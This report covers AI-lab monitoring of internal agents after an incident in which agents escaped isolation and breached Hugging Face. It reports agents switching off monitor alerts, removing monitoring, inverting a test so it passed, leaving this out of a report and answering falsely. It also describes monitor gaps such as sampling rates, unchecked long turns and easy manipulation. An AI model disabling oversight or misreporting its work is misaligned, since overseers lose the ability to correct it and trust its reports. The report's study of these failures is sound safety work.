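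The investigators could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they delegated most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents produced well over a thousand pages, at a cost of roughly $400,000 in model usage. One agent missed a large amount of data in an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described a misleading change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was deceptive. GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, so the investigators were relying on a model involved in the incident to help explain it. The investigators noticed no lies, but they are not confident that they would have caught any.

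OpenAI and the investigators agreed to leave some important questions out of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not assess how well the safeguards worked, whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would prevent another attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants independent investigations to also examine the causes in training and the planned fixes, and acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

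### What OpenAI changed, and the results so far

In August, OpenAI announced wider chain-of-thought monitoring that covers training and testing, and the company aims to include every task in which a model can use tools. The monitors check sequences of actions as well as reasoning. OpenAI also changed its rules for staff. A severe alert now pages them at any hour, and they are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the responders of 27 June would have been expected to pause the run unless they could show that the alert was false.

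OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (29 October 2026) describes the system's layers. First, probes screen the model's activations. A reviewing model then reads the agent's recent reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent reconstructs the whole task. For sensitive work, a further layer compares the transcript with network logs, which should help when the transcript contains false results.

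OpenAI also sends the reviewing model a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. If the probes always miss a new kind of misbehaviour, it would have to occur about 14 times for the reviewing model to have an even chance of seeing it. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that training runs for the most capable models and internal coding work skip the probes and go straight to the reviewing model. In these cases, the model reads the activity whenever the agent finishes a turn or summarises its earlier work to free up space. A long turn can therefore go unchecked for some time, and OpenAI is moving to checks at least every 30 minutes.

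OpenAI reports that when it replayed the Hugging Face records through the new system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. Diario TI notes that no independent check of this result has appeared. The 30-minute figure also depends on what counts as the escape. OpenAI's August timeline has agents on the public internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, about 76 hours before they first obtained confidential data from Hugging Face's servers. The replay seems to count from a later event, probably the escapes of 9 July. A replay also tests only the alert, not how people respond to it, and in June OpenAI's responders had an alert and did not stop the run.

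The September case is better evidence because detection and review both began during the training run. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitors flagged an agent's unauthorised internet access within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. This is only one case, and the system may have missed others.

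From 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring as it stood before the expansion. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), a comparison of the three companies, reports that about 10% of the coding-agent traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. In March, OpenAI had said it monitored 99.9% of such traffic. Coverage may have fallen after March, or the two figures may measure different things, but either way a company's own coverage figure needs checking. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026), OpenAI says it has since fixed the weaknesses that affect its production safeguards, but METR has not verified this.

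Monitoring can cover most activity without alerting a person to a problem. Diario TI reports that, outside the training of OpenAI's most advanced models, the company's alerts reach people only during working hours, and alerts for internal coding traffic are switched off.

### Two agents that weakened their own monitoring

Mynavi News' *OpenAIのAIエージェントが監視機能を無効化、指示を誤解して警告停止やコード削除* (2026) describes both October cases, which came after OpenAI had begun to expand its monitoring. In the first, a researcher asked an agent to turn employees' feedback into test tasks and told it not to send messages, to prevent leaks. A second agent, which did part of the work, initially planned to keep the monitor's alerts, but the first agent decided that the instruction covered them too and had them switched off. The monitor kept running and saved its findings but no longer alerted the researcher. A planted case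 can reveal this kind of silent failure, which a simple heartbeat would miss.

In the second case, an agent was moving code from one place to another. The new version lacked the monitoring, and a test that should have checked that the monitoring was there now checked that it was missing, so anyone who looked only at the test result would have seen a pass. The agent's final report did not mention the removal, and when someone asked about it, the agent gave an answer that OpenAI calls false.

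OpenAI detected both cases the same day, but neither agent's run stopped automatically (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). Only the highest severity level triggers an automatic stop, and neither case had reached it. That threshold looks too high for this kind of event, since an agent that disables monitoring also removes the means of judging how severe its later actions are. OpenAI has since changed its automatic reviewer to stop work when an agent tries to disable monitoring, and is building a system that ends any job without the required monitoring. It has not concluded that either agent meant to evade oversight.

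### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic described its monitoring in an August risk report, using data up to 15 July, before it disclosed its own incidents. According to Diario TI's comparison, an automated system reviews transcripts of internal use afterwards, using models weaker than the ones they check. Anthropic says it monitors most high-risk use but gives no percentage. It reviews only a 0.2% sample of some traffic, and the incidents in its cybersecurity tests occurred in that traffic. If the sample consists of whole transcripts chosen at random, it would have had only an 18% chance of including any part of an incident spread over 100 transcripts.

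A METR researcher spent three weeks in March testing part of Anthropic's monitoring. He found that a bug left some agents' work unreviewed and that very basic manipulation could fool the monitors. Anthropic fixed the bug within a day. In October, METR reviewed the August report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities rather than to the safeguards.

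Google DeepMind has also published an account of how it monitors its internal agents. By 30 October, OpenAI and Anthropic had put their monitoring through outside reviews, but Google DeepMind had not. All three companies rely on reading their models' reasoning, which they consider a fragile source.
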